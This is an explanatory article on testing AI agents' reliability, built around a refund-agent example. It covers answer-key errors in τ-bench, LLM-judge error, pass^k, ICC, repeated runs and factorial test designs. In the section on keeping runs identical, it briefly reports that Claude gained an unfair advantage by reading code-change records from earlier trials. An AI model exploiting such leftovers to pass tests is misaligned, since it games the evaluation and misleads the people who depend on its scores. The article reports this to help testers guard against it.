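All of these claims depend on correct scoring. If the answer key for a task is wrong, an agent that does the task properly will fail every time. Its record on that task will look like agent B's on a voucher order, and more trials will make the tester more confident of a systematic failure that doesn't exist. Ambiguous tasks cause false random failures. Suppose a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" and has two on file, but the key accepts only one. An agent that picks a card at random will fail about half the time.

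Cuadron and colleagues found both problems in τ-bench, a widely used test from 2024 in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. They corrected the answers for 24 of the 50 airline tasks. One original answer required the agent to send a passenger $150 for a delay, although the airline's policy allowed this only if the passenger changed or cancelled the booking. Another charged for two bags that should have been free. Another accepted three changes to a booking in only one order. The instructions for 31 of the 50 tasks also lacked necessary detail.

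GPT-5's success rate rose from 45.3% on the original airline tasks to 78.9% on the revised ones, eliminating about three-fifths of its apparent failures, although the fuller instructions may also have made some tasks easier. At least one correction is debatable. In that task, a customer says that someone has already approved a cancellation by phone. The old answer key has the agent only look up the booking, while the new one has it cancel, which a cautious airline might not want. The errors were still present in the 2025 version of the test. The software vendor Future AGI reports that the 2026 version includes more than 75 task fixes.

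Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used only the 26 of 50 airline tasks that had no known errors. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, the group's public results page, lists 13 agents with success rates from 21.3% to 58.8% on all 50 tasks, and from 32.1% to 83.1% on the 26. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better on the 26 tasks, since a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident.

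Consistency between repeated runs did not reliably improve. On a scale where 1 means that every task always succeeds or always fails, the 13 agents average 0.52 on both sets. One plausible reason is that a wrong answer key makes an agent fail consistently while an ambiguous task makes it fail erratically, so removing the first kind of task lowers consistency and removing the second raises it. A tester who looked only at consistency would have missed the faults in the test.

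### When another model does the scoring

Few teams can afford to have people read thousands of conversations, so testers often use a second language model to judge the agent. The judge makes random and systematic errors of its own. If its verdict on the same conversation varies, a perfectly repeatable agent will look erratic. If it always misreads one rule in the policy, the agent will appear to have a systematic failure that it doesn't have.

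Ma and colleagues measured the judge's variation separately from the agent's. When they ran both the agent and the judge afresh three times, the overall success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When they kept the conversations fixed and repeated only the judging, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. The judge may therefore account for much of the variation that a tester would attribute to the agent. If the judge's verdicts vary independently across tasks, these figures imply that two verdicts on the same conversation disagree roughly 3% to 5% of the time. This estimate is crude because it rests on three repeats, but it is as large as the failure rates the shop wants to measure.

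Repeating a test can't reveal errors that the judge makes every time, so to find those, three experts scored 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, failed 12 of the 44 runs that most of the experts passed, and passed 2 of the 56 that they failed. The paper calls this conservative, which is fair for agents that succeed less than half the time, but it would be seriously misleading for a reliable agent. If an agent truly fails on 2% of refunds, a judge with these error rates will report a failure rate of about 29%, and nearly all of the reported failures will be false.

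If the judge fails a share f of good runs and passes a share m of bad ones, the tester can recover the true failure rate p from the reported rate r:

p = (r − f) / (1 − f − m)

The correction works badly when f is much larger than p, because a small error in estimating f can then exceed the failure rate itself. Scores also depend on the judge. A judge from the Qwen family scored Qwen agents 6.8 percentage points higher than a Gemini judge did, but scored other agents only 1.3 points higher.

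### Auditing failures and successes

People tend to check failures and leave successes alone. This can only lower the failure count, making the agent look more reliable, so the shop should check the successes too.

1. Two people score the same 50 runs independently, using only the written claim and the policy. Where they disagree, they clarify the rules before anyone scores the main test. Raw agreement can mislead them when most runs pass. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which two graders agree on 90% of cases, although chance alone would produce 82%.
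2. They read every recorded failure, or a random sample if there are hundreds. For each one they check whether the key follows the policy, whether the request had a single right answer, and whether the tools and the simulated customer worked. Only then do they look for the agent's mistake. Tasks that failed on every attempt come first.
3. They read a random sample of successes and look in the database for changes that nobody requested. They also check whether the agent could have seen the answers. In December 2025 Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* withdrew the results of one agent because its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.
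4. They take an extra sample of successes with large payments or an unexpected number of changes to records, where an error would be costly. When they estimate the overall failure rate, they give these runs only the weight that such runs have in the whole test.
5. When they correct a key or a rule, they rescore every run that it affects, including the successes.

Suppose the judge reports 60 failures in the shop's 3,000 trials, exactly 2%. The auditors find that 15 of them were correct refunds, which leaves 45 failures, or 1.5%. They then read 300 randomly chosen successes and find 3 wrong refunds. At that rate, the 2,940 reported successes contain about 29 more failures, which brings the total to about 74, or 2.5%. But 3 out of 300 is a rough estimate. The true share of failures among the reported successes could be anywhere between about 0.2% and 2.9%, which puts the agent's failure rate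 between 1.7% and 4.3%, so the auditors would have to read many more successes before the shop could decide.

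## Repeating identical tasks to measure random failure

The shop's claim is based on 3,000 different requests, each run once. A single failure doesn't show whether the agent would fail on the same request again. To find out, the tester has to give it the identical request several times. A repeated test has n tasks and K runs of each task. For the refund agents, the tester could take one request of each of the 100 types and run it ten times, for 1,000 trials in total. One request per type is enough for A and B, because they treat all requests of a type alike. A real agent may not, so several requests per type would be better.

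### Keeping the runs identical

Before each run, the tester restores the order database, the date the agent sees and any files it can edit, then starts a new conversation. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted memory can make several trials fail together. Leftovers can also help an agent. In some of Anthropic's tests, its Claude model gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes from earlier trials. A refund agent could likewise benefit from notes it had left on a customer's account in an earlier trial.

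A cache can make an agent look more consistent than it is. Some systems save a model's answer and return it whenever the identical request comes in again, so ten runs of a task would give one result copied ten times. Agent A would then fail all ten runs on about five types of task and none on the rest, just like B. The tester should switch off this kind of cache unless customers will get the saved answers too.

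If a second language model plays the customer, its wording will vary between runs, so some of the variation in results will come from the customer rather than the agent. The tester can keep the opening message and the facts given to the customer the same in every run, but later replies will still depend on what the agent asks.

The order of the runs also matters. Agent C fails only while the ledger is under maintenance. If the tester finishes all ten runs of one request before starting the next, all ten runs of a few requests may fall within a maintenance period, and C will look like B. It is safer to run every request once, then every request a second time, and so on, with the rounds at different hours. Maintenance then makes many requests fail in the same round, which suggests that the failures depend on the time and not on the type of request.

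The test machines need the same limits as the real ones. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from Anthropic, describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. When the test system stopped every run that exceeded its recommended memory or processor allowance, 5.8% of tasks failed because of the infrastructure. With no limits, 0.5% did, and the agent's success rate was 6 percentage points higher, a difference larger than agent A's failure rate. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when they are busy. It hasn't measured this, but it recommends testing at several times and on several days.

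The drawback of spreading the runs out is that conditions nobody controls will change between them. Runs within the same hour show how much the agent varies when its surroundings are nearly constant, while runs on different days also include the effect of changes in those surroundings. A tester with the resources does some of each, because neither kind of run gives the "true" random variation.

### Why identical runs give different results

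A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the token with the highest score. Even at temperature 0, repeating the same request often produces different text.

Servers usually process requests from many users together in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), gives this variation in batch size as the main reason why outputs vary. Batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and this can change the result because computers round. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum post about the company's article, gives an extreme example in which a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and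 then subtracts 10²⁰. It gets 0 because it has rounded the 0.1 away, but it would get 0.1 if it subtracted 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1. The differences inside a language model are normally tiny, but they can decide which token the model picks when two have almost equal scores.

Once two runs differ by a single token, the model is continuing a different text in each, and an agent may then take different actions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two runs at temperature 0 in which an agent had to add the same feature to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, the agent wrote in one run that it would search for a particular piece of code, and in the other that it would check the source code. In the run with the narrower search, it looked in a single file, put its change in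 the wrong place and broke the program. In the other, it searched a whole folder and solved the task.

Setting the temperature to 0 delayed such differences but didn't make the scores steadier. For DeepSWE-preview, one of the models, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by token 5 at the recommended temperature and by token 56 at temperature 0. The agent's success rate also fell, from 31.4% to 20.4%. The test should therefore use the same temperature the shop will use, because a tester who sets it to 0 to get more consistent results may be testing a worse agent than the one customers will use.

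Tools add variation of their own. A search may rank its results differently, or an order lookup may time out in one run but not the next. Unless the log records such timeouts, their effect counts as random.

### Measuring the variation

It helps to lay out the results in a grid before calculating anything, with a row for each type of request and a column for each round. With agent A, about 60 of the 100 rows will have no failures, 32 will have one, 7 will have two and perhaps one will have three. With agent B, five rows will contain only failures and the other 95 will have none. A column full of failures suggests that something went wrong during that round.

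The number of failures per type also has a variance, which over K runs is

K × E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] + K² × Var[p(x)]

Over ten runs, the variance in failures per type is 10 × 0.0475 = 0.475 for A, where only the random term contributes, and 100 × 0.0475 = 4.75 for B, where only the systematic term does. Both agents average half a failure per type, but B's failures are concentrated in far fewer types.

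Two runs are enough to tell A from B. On average, A will fail twice on the same request for only 0.25 of the 100 types, while B will do so for 5. More runs are useful for in-between agents such as D, which fails 40% of the time on ten types and 10% of the time on another ten, and for studying a particular type. Ten runs aren't many for that, since an agent that fails 5% of the time on a type has a 60% chance of getting through all ten without a failure.

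Agent developers more often report pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. For A, pass^10 is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599. For B it is 0.95, because the same 95 types succeed every time. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It is useful when somebody can recognise and use a single good result, such as a program that passes a set of tests. It is less suitable for tasks such as issuing refunds, where failed attempts also affect the customer.

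Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and so passes three in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. That is correct only if the agent has the same 75% chance on every task. If it always succeeds on three-quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, pass^3 is 75%. Evaluators therefore have to calculate pass^k for each task separately rather than from the overall success rate.

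Suppose the agent succeeds in c of the K runs of a task. Write (a choose b) for the number of ways to pick b things out of a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The usual estimates are

pass^k = average over tasks of (c choose k) / (K choose k)

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (K − c choose k) / (K choose k)

The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, 56 of the 252 possible selections of five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 for that task is 22%. Calculating 0.8⁵ would give 33%, but that method overestimates pass^k on average because it treats the observed 80% as exact. Counting selections requires at least k runs of each task, so a tester who wants pass^10 needs at least ten.

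The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between tasks. It is the systematic term divided by the total variance, so it is 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.31 for D. The standard way to estimate it is an analysis of variance. Let mᵢ be the share of runs of task i that failed and m the share of all runs that failed. Then

MSB = K × Σ(mᵢ − m)² / (n − 1)

MSW = K × Σmᵢ(1 − mᵢ) / (n(K − 1))

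ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (K − 1) × MSW)

MSB measures the variation between tasks, and MSW measures the variation between runs of the same task. The formula subtracts MSW because chance alone makes the tasks' observed failure rates differ, even for an agent like A. If the estimate comes out slightly below zero, the tester can treat it as zero. If the agent never fails, there is no variation and the ICC is undefined.

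Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as the average of (2p(x) − 1)². This equals 1 minus four times the random term, so it is 0.81 for A and 1 for B. Their formula uses observed failure rates and comes out too high when there are few runs, since a task that fails in none of five runs counts as perfectly consistent. The average estimate for A would be 0.85 with five runs, 0.905 with two and always 1 with a single run. A tester can correct an estimate C by replacing it with 1 − (1 − C) × K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs per task.

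| Agent | pass^10 | Variance of failures per type, ten runs | ICC | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.599 | 0.475 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.95 | 4.75 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.835 | 1.78 | 0.31 | 0.87 |

None of these numbers can replace the failure rate. An agent that fails on every request has an outcome consistency of 1. An agent that fails at random on one request in 10,000 has an ICC of 0, the same as A, though a shop would be happy to use it. The ICC also depends on which tasks are in the test. D fails 40% of the time on each of its ten worst types, so if the tester runs it on only those, the ICC falls from 0.31 to 0.

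### How much coding agents vary

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest of the recent experiments. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real program and automatic tests check whether it succeeded. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 trials.

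The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For example, an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B solved 23.9% of the tasks on average, but anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% in a single run. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points from one run, and some of those improvements are probably luck.

DeepSWE-preview, run in its training scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Its pass^5, the average chance of solving a task in all five of five attempts, was 15.5%. Pass^5 would have been only 0.5% (0.344⁵) if the agent had had the same 34.4% chance on every task, and 34.4% if it had always solved the same tasks. So the agent could nearly always do some tasks and hardly ever do others, but its success on many depended on chance.

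The variation between whole runs supports this. If the agent had had the same chance of success on every task, its scores on 500 tasks would have had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, but the actual figure was 1.5. Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails add nothing to the variation between runs, and (1.5/2.1)² is about a half, so roughly half the variance in this agent's outcomes was random. This is a rough estimate, because ten runs don't determine a standard deviation very precisely.

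In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test of a coding assistant based on GLM-5.1, a mid-range model they chose because they expected its results to vary. They paired each of 16 scenarios with a neutral and a rude simulated user, making 32 tasks, and ran the assistant five times on each. It passed the automatic checks every time on 15 tasks, failed every time on 1, and passed some runs and failed others on 16.

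The table compares this result with two agents from the larger experiment. The last column gives the share of tasks that would have succeeded all five times if every task had been equally likely to succeed.

| Agent's model | Success rate | Passed all five | Varied | Failed all five | Passed all five, if chances were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% | 0.5% |
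| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% | 10.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 72.5% | 46.9% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 20.0% |

GLM-5.1 had the highest success rate of the three, but its results also varied between repeats on the most tasks. A higher success rate therefore doesn't always come with more repeatable results. The tasks and scaffolds differed, so the comparison doesn't show that GLM-5.1 is less consistent.

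Half the tasks gave varying results, although Podivilov and colleagues conclude that the variation comes from a small set of unstable tasks. Some of the 15 tasks that always passed are probably unstable too, because a task that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row.

These results also illustrate how to calculate the ICC. Of the 32 tasks, 15 passed all five runs, 4 passed four, 4 passed three, 5 passed two, 3 passed one and 1 passed none. This gives an MSB of 0.5 and an MSW of 0.128, so the ICC is (0.5 − 0.128) / (0.5 + 4 × 0.128), or 0.37. About a third of the variance is between tasks, and the rest is random. Outcome consistency is 0.59 by the usual formula, but 0.49 after correcting for having only five runs.

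Longer tasks may vary more between runs, because small differences have more time to grow. In *ARIA*, Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026) had a group of AI agents test a car's touchscreen system, and repeated six of the test scenarios five times each. Three scenarios gave the same result every time, two gave the same result in four of the five runs, and one gave a mixture of passes, reported faults and crashes. The scenario with mixed results needed the most steps, but one with identical results was nearly as long, so six scenarios are too few to establish a rule.

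The three models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested date from 2025, and the results for GLM-5.1 are from July 2026. An agent with a newer model may vary much less on the same tasks, and refunds are probably easier than programming, so the shop can't take its own agent's random failure rate from any of these experiments.

### Does a better agent need a higher ICC?

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues recommend that developers report the ICC next to the success rate. In October 2025 they ran several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, up to 64 times per question on two sets of questions, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA has questions for a general assistant at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES has questions that require information from several documents.

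The paper's formula for the variation between tasks uses the variance of the tasks' average scores without correcting for chance. With T runs per task, chance adds the within-task variance divided by T, and the standard formula subtracts this amount. Without the subtraction, agent A, whose true ICC is 0, would appear to have an ICC of about 1/(T + 1), which is 0.33 with two runs and 0.09 with ten.

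The published results are what one would expect from this omission. For GPT-5 on the easiest GAIA questions, the reported ICC falls from 0.797 with two runs to 0.774 with 64. Based on the 64-run figure, the uncorrected formula should give 0.796 for two runs. The same calculation comes within about 0.01 of the reported figure for five of the six combinations of model and difficulty level. The exception is GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where it gives 0.48 and the paper reports 0.43.

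The paper attributes the fall to early overestimates that settle as runs accumulate, so it recommends 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex ones. The correction would remove most of the fall, so a tester with many tasks can get a reasonable estimate from far fewer runs. The ICCs based on 64 runs are nearly right even without the correction. The largest change I could find by this arithmetic is from 0.304 to 0.296.

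Mustahsan and colleagues also advise developers who are replacing one agent with another that "accuracy improvements are only trustworthy if ICC also improves". A developer who followed this rule would distrust real improvements to either refund agent. B already has an ICC of 1, so no replacement could raise it. If a developer repaired four of B's five bad types, its failure rate would fall from 5% to 1%, but its ICC would stay at 1. If a developer cut A's failure rate from 5% to 1% on every type, its ICC would stay at 0.

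Their results include a similar case. On 50 FRAMES questions, both models used web search, and GPT-5 had a success rate of 77% and an ICC of 0.50, while GPT-4o had 64% and 0.74. GPT-5 varied more between runs, with a random term of about 0.089 against 0.063. But pass^2 equals the success rate minus the random term, which makes it 68% for GPT-5 and 57% for GPT-4o, so GPT-5 was still the better choice for someone who needed two correct answers in a row. The order might reverse for a longer series, so a buyer who needs ten correct answers in a row would need to compare pass^10.

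The advice still has some merit, because when an agent is one part of a larger system, the other parts can allow for failures that always happen in the same circumstances, as B's do. But the ICC alone can't show whether a gain in accuracy is real, since that depends on how uncertain the two success rates are.

### Rerunning a single failure

Suppose the agent gets a voucher refund wrong during the main test. The obvious way to check whether the failure was random is to restore the database and run the same request again.

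Suppose that after the first failure, the tester thinks the agent either always fails on this type of request or fails 5% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. A second failure is certain if the agent always fails and has a probability of 0.05 otherwise, so it makes the odds 20 to 1 that the agent always fails. A third failure makes them 400 to 1. If any rerun succeeds, the agent doesn't always fail under these conditions.

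Equal odds after the first failure are reasonable if about 5 task types in 100 always fail and the rest fail 5% of the time, because each group then produces about half of all failures. If only one type in 1,000 always fails, the odds after the first failure are about 50 to 1 against the task being one that always fails. That explanation is still less likely than not if the task fails again when repeated, but a second failed repeat raises the odds to about 8 to 1 in its favour.

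A type that fails 40% of the time is harder to rule out, since each repeated failure multiplies the odds by only 2.5.

| Repeated failures | Odds of "always" against "5% of the time" | Odds of "always" against "40% of the time" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 400 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 3 | 8,000 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 4 | 160,000 to 1 | 39 to 1 |

Two reruns are therefore enough to pick out the requests that deserve more attention, and four or five give a better idea of whether each failure is random or systematic. The calculation assumes that the reruns are independent. Agent C's reruns would not be independent if they all fell within one maintenance period, so some should take place on another day. If those succeed after the earlier ones failed, the tester should compare the logs to see what changed.

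If the agent fails every time, the task itself may be broken. Anthropic says this is usually the cause when a leading model never passes a task in many attempts. To check, the tester can have a staff member follow the policy and process the refund in the test system. If the scorer accepts the result, the task is sound and the agent is at fault.

If the agent sometimes succeeds, the tester can compare its successful runs with its failed ones. In the Django example, the two diverged when the agent chose where to search. A tester who compares several pairs of refund conversations may find that they all diverge at the same step, such as where the agent either checks the voucher's value or assumes it. The developer could then require the check to reduce a failure that had looked random.

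Reruns can measure random failure only if they use the same agent. Azevedo and colleagues automatically repeated every scenario that had ended in a reported fault or an error, but they used a stronger model. Of the 21 repeated scenarios, 7 had a better result. This was a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it can't show whether the original failures were random, because the stronger model might always succeed at scenarios the weaker one always failed.

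The tester must also keep the original failure in the results. If the tester reruns each failure once and replaces it with any successful rerun, A's measured failure rate will drop from 5% to about 0.25%, although customers will still get the wrong refund one time in 20.

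## Changing the conditions to find systematic failure

Repeating one request can't reveal a failure that occurs only with a different kind of request, so the tester also has to change the conditions. Nobody can try every condition, so the tester needs good reasons for the ones they choose and a plan for combining them.

### Choosing what to vary

The shop's log is the best place to start, because it contains the conditions that customers create. Complaints and corrections are especially useful. If staff often had to redo refunds on discounted orders, the agent may get those wrong too. Incidents at other companies and knowledge of how the agent works can suggest more conditions. A developer who knows that the agent copies dates between tools can test it with 03/11/2026, which is 3 November in Britain and 11 March in America. Because the agent has a £200 limit, orders of £199, £200 and £201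 are worth testing.

| Condition | Usual setting | Setting to try | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Full sentences | Fragments, typos and abbreviations | The agent misreads what the customer wants |
| Data format | 2026-11-03 | 03/11/2026 | It swaps the day and the month |
| Tool faults | Payment tool works | Payment goes through but the reply times out | It pays again |
| Account type | Personal | Business | It applies the wrong tax rule |
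| Language | English only | English with a German delivery notice pasted in | It misses a fact in the notice |
| Load | Quiet | Busy | It gives up on a slow tool |
| Date | Middle of the return period | Last day of the return period | It refuses a valid return |

Load can take any value, so the tester has to divide it into levels, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out for all continuous conditions. If the agent starts to fail at 900 requests an hour but the test's "busy" level is 500, the tester will miss the problem.

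Testers can misjudge what is difficult for a model. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from February 2026, describes a statistical analysis of 22 language models on three sets of questions. One set, GPQA-Diamond, contains science questions that their writers had labelled by difficulty, but the labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. A tester should therefore include some conditions that look harmless.

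Changes to the conditions should also mirror actual use, as Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Consistency as a Testable Property*. In one of their tests, a coding agent had to fetch its task description from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. They consider that change realistic, but consider renaming things at random in a program less so.

Some changes don't affect the correct outcome. A refund request full of typos should lead to the same refund as one without typos, so the tester can reuse the answer key. If the tester switches to a business account, different rules may apply, and the tester then has to write a new answer.

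### Finding a failure that needs two conditions

Suppose an agent always fails when a refund is both partial and in a foreign currency, and never fails otherwise. If each feature occurs independently in 10% of requests, 1% of requests have both.

If the tester picks 300 requests at random from the log, on average three will have both features. There is a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that none will.

Many testers would instead vary one factor at a time, starting with a full refund in pounds, then trying a partial refund in pounds, and then a full refund in euros. The agent gets all three right, however often the tester repeats them, because none of them is a partial refund in euros.

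A factorial design tests every combination of conditions. Two conditions with two settings each, such as two features that can be present or absent, give four combinations, or cells. If the tester runs 30 trials in each cell and the agent always fails when both features are present, all 30 trials in that cell will fail.

| Design | Trials | Trials with both features | Chance of missing the failure |
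|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 300 | 3 on average | 4.9% |
| Random sample | 120 | 1.2 on average | 30% |
| One factor at a time | 120 | 0 | 100% |
| Factorial, four cells of 30 | 120 | 30 | 0% |

In the factorial test, 25% of trials fail, but only 1% of real requests would. To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester must weight each cell by its share of real requests, which is 81% for full refunds in pounds, 9% for each of the two cells with one unusual feature, and 1% for the cell with both. A random sample needs no weighting. It can also include combinations nobody thought of, so a factorial test can't replace it.

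The 30 trials per cell are more than enough to detect an agent that always fails on the combination. If the agent failed on it only 10% of the time, there would be a 4% chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials.

The number of cells grows quickly. The seven conditions in the first table have 128 combinations even with just two settings each, and 30 trials of each would come to 3,840. A pairwise design is much smaller, because it includes every pair of settings but not every larger combination. For three conditions, four rows are enough:

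| Row | Refund | Currency | Order lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Pounds | Normal |
| 2 | Full | Foreign | Slow |
| 3 | Partial | Pounds | Slow |
| 4 | Partial | Foreign | Normal |

With seven conditions that each have two settings, a tester can choose eight configurations so that any two conditions appear in all four combinations of their settings. At 30 trials per configuration, this takes 240 trials, compared with 3,840 for all 128 possible configurations.

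In the example, row 4 fails, but the tester can't tell why from the table alone. Row 4 is also the only row that combines a partial refund with a normal lookup, so that pair could be the cause. To find out, the tester can start from row 4 and change one setting at a time. The agent succeeds when the refund is changed to a full one, and also when the currency is changed to pounds, but it still fails with a slow lookup. The failure therefore needs both a partial refund and a foreign currency, and the lookup speed is irrelevant. Changing one setting at a time is a good way to explain a failure that needs two conditions once the tester has found it, but a poor way to find it in the first place.

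A pairwise design can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. None of the four rows above combines a partial refund, a foreign currency and a slow lookup. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) cites NIST for the claim that combinations of at most four to six conditions can trigger all software failures, and reports the view that pairs are not enough for critical software. This evidence is from conventional programs, where a failure often depends on a few explicit checks in the code. A language model's response can depend on every word of a long conversation, so there is less reason to expect a small limit for an agent.

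The coverage of a pairwise design also depends on how the tester defines the conditions. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, makes this point about changes to pictures and text. Suppose the shop tries three styles of wording, each at three strengths, and three kinds of data format, also at three strengths. If the tester treats these as two conditions with nine settings each, covering every pair takes all 81 combinations. If the tester treats style, strength of style, format and strength of format as four conditions, nine rows are enough. But those rows leave out the other 72 combinations, which could include heavy typos with a particular date format.

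When there are too many conditions even for this, a program can use the results so far to decide what to try next. *STELLAR* (2026) uses this approach on applications built on language models, and compares it with random tests and with tests based on combinations of four features. It counts failures per test and groups similar failures, since a hundred versions of the same mistake are less informative than ten different ones. Because this kind of search looks for failures, the share of its tests that fail doesn't measure how often customers would see one.

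### A model with interactions

Results are rarely as clear as 30 failures out of 30. An agent usually fails now and then in every cell, and the tester wants to know which conditions make failure more likely. A logistic model is the usual tool:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁P + b₂F + b₃PF + u

Here p is the probability of failure, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of failure. P is 1 for a partial refund and 0 for a full one, and F is 1 for a foreign currency and 0 for pounds. The term u is specific to each task and accounts for some orders being harder than others for reasons the tester hasn't recorded.

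Suppose the agent has these failure rates on a typical task, for which u is 0:

| Refund | Failure rate | Odds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full, pounds | 2% | 0.020 |
| Partial, pounds | 4% | 0.042 |
| Full, foreign currency | 4% | 0.042 |
| Partial, foreign currency | 60% | 1.5 |

Each feature alone multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.04, so b₁ and b₂ are both log 2.04, or 0.71. Without an interaction, the two features together would multiply the odds by 2.04 × 2.04, or 4.17, and the agent would fail on 7.8% of requests that had both. It actually fails on 60% of them, so the odds are 17.6 times as high as they would be without an interaction. The interaction term b₃ is log 17.6, or 2.87. If b₃ were zero, each feature would have the same effect on the odds whether or not the other was present.

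Across the four equal-sized cells, partial refunds fail 32% of the time and full refunds 3%. A tester who looked only at this comparison, and not at the interaction, might send all partial refunds to staff. Partial refunds make up 10% of the agent's work, but only a tenth of them are a serious problem.

The model includes the term u because repeated runs of the same order aren't independent evidence. If the tester runs one confusing foreign order ten times and the agent fails every time, a model without u would count this as ten separate signs that foreign currency causes failure. Testers usually assume that the values of u follow a normal distribution around zero and estimate its spread from the data. Statisticians call this a mixed model. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes its use in military trials, where the groups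 are often days. A term for each day accounts for good and bad days and still lets the testers draw conclusions beyond the few days they observed.

NIST AI 800-3 proposes mixed models for AI evaluations. It separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is more uncertain because the test contains only some of them. The shop needs to know accuracy on the wider population, since it will never receive exactly the same orders as in its test again. According to NIST, mixed models often give narrower margins of error than simple averages but rely on more assumptions.

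The same statistical models can separate variation between questions from variation within them. The AI models that NIST tested averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Results for each question were more consistent on the table questions than on the logic questions, but performance differed more from question to question.

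A biased grader can distort the estimates too. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that automated graders may favour longer answers or a particular style. If the agent writes shorter replies to customers who write short messages, a grader that favours longer answers will make short messages appear to cause failures. The institute proposes models that estimate the grader's biases and the agent's performance together.

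A logistic model also handles the clearest results poorly. If all 30 trials fail in one cell and none fail in the other three, the estimate of b₃ has no finite value, and the software may report an enormous number with an even larger margin of error. The tester can then report just the counts, or use a Bayesian version of the model that assumes from the start that extremely large effects are unlikely.

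### False alarms

Agent A fails on 5% of requests whatever the conditions, but a tester who examines enough conditions will still find some that seem to matter. Seven conditions form 21 pairs, so testing each condition and each pair takes 28 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%.

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence for each effect. Dividing 5% by the 28 comparisons gives a threshold of about 0.18%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But a stricter threshold makes it easier to miss a real effect, and it works only if the tester counts every comparison, including any they thought of after seeing the results.

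It is often better to use the first round to identify possible patterns, then check them with fresh trials. Suppose the tester divides A's results into 28 groups of 30 trials. If failures are random, the chance that at least one group contains five or more is about 36%. If business accounts are one such group, 5 failures out of 30 looks like a failure rate of 17%, more than three times the average.

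The tester then picks 60 new requests from business accounts and decides in advance to treat the effect as confirmed if at least seven fail. The chance of seven or more failures is 3% if business accounts make no difference and 89% if they raise the failure rate to one in six. The tester should estimate the size of the effect from the new trials alone. The first estimate is likely to be too high, because the tester chose this group for having so many failures.

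The new trials should use different orders, since something else about the first ones may have caused the failures. It also helps to run each new order in two versions that differ only in the suspected condition. If the orders repeatedly fail in euros but succeed in pounds, currency is a much better explanation than the customer's wording or the day of the week.

### What the Princeton study found

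Rabanser and colleagues ran one of the broadest studies of how agents respond to changed conditions. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors.

Each agent attempted every task five times under unchanged conditions, with the temperature at 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers then changed three things, one at a time:

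- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, like the messages of a hurried customer. In tasks with a simulated customer, it continued in a matching style.
- A program interfered with tool calls, each with a probability of 0.2. The most common faults were timeouts, server errors and messages that the agent had made too many requests.
- The format of the data changed. In the airline tasks, for example, "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and "flight_number" became "flightNumber".

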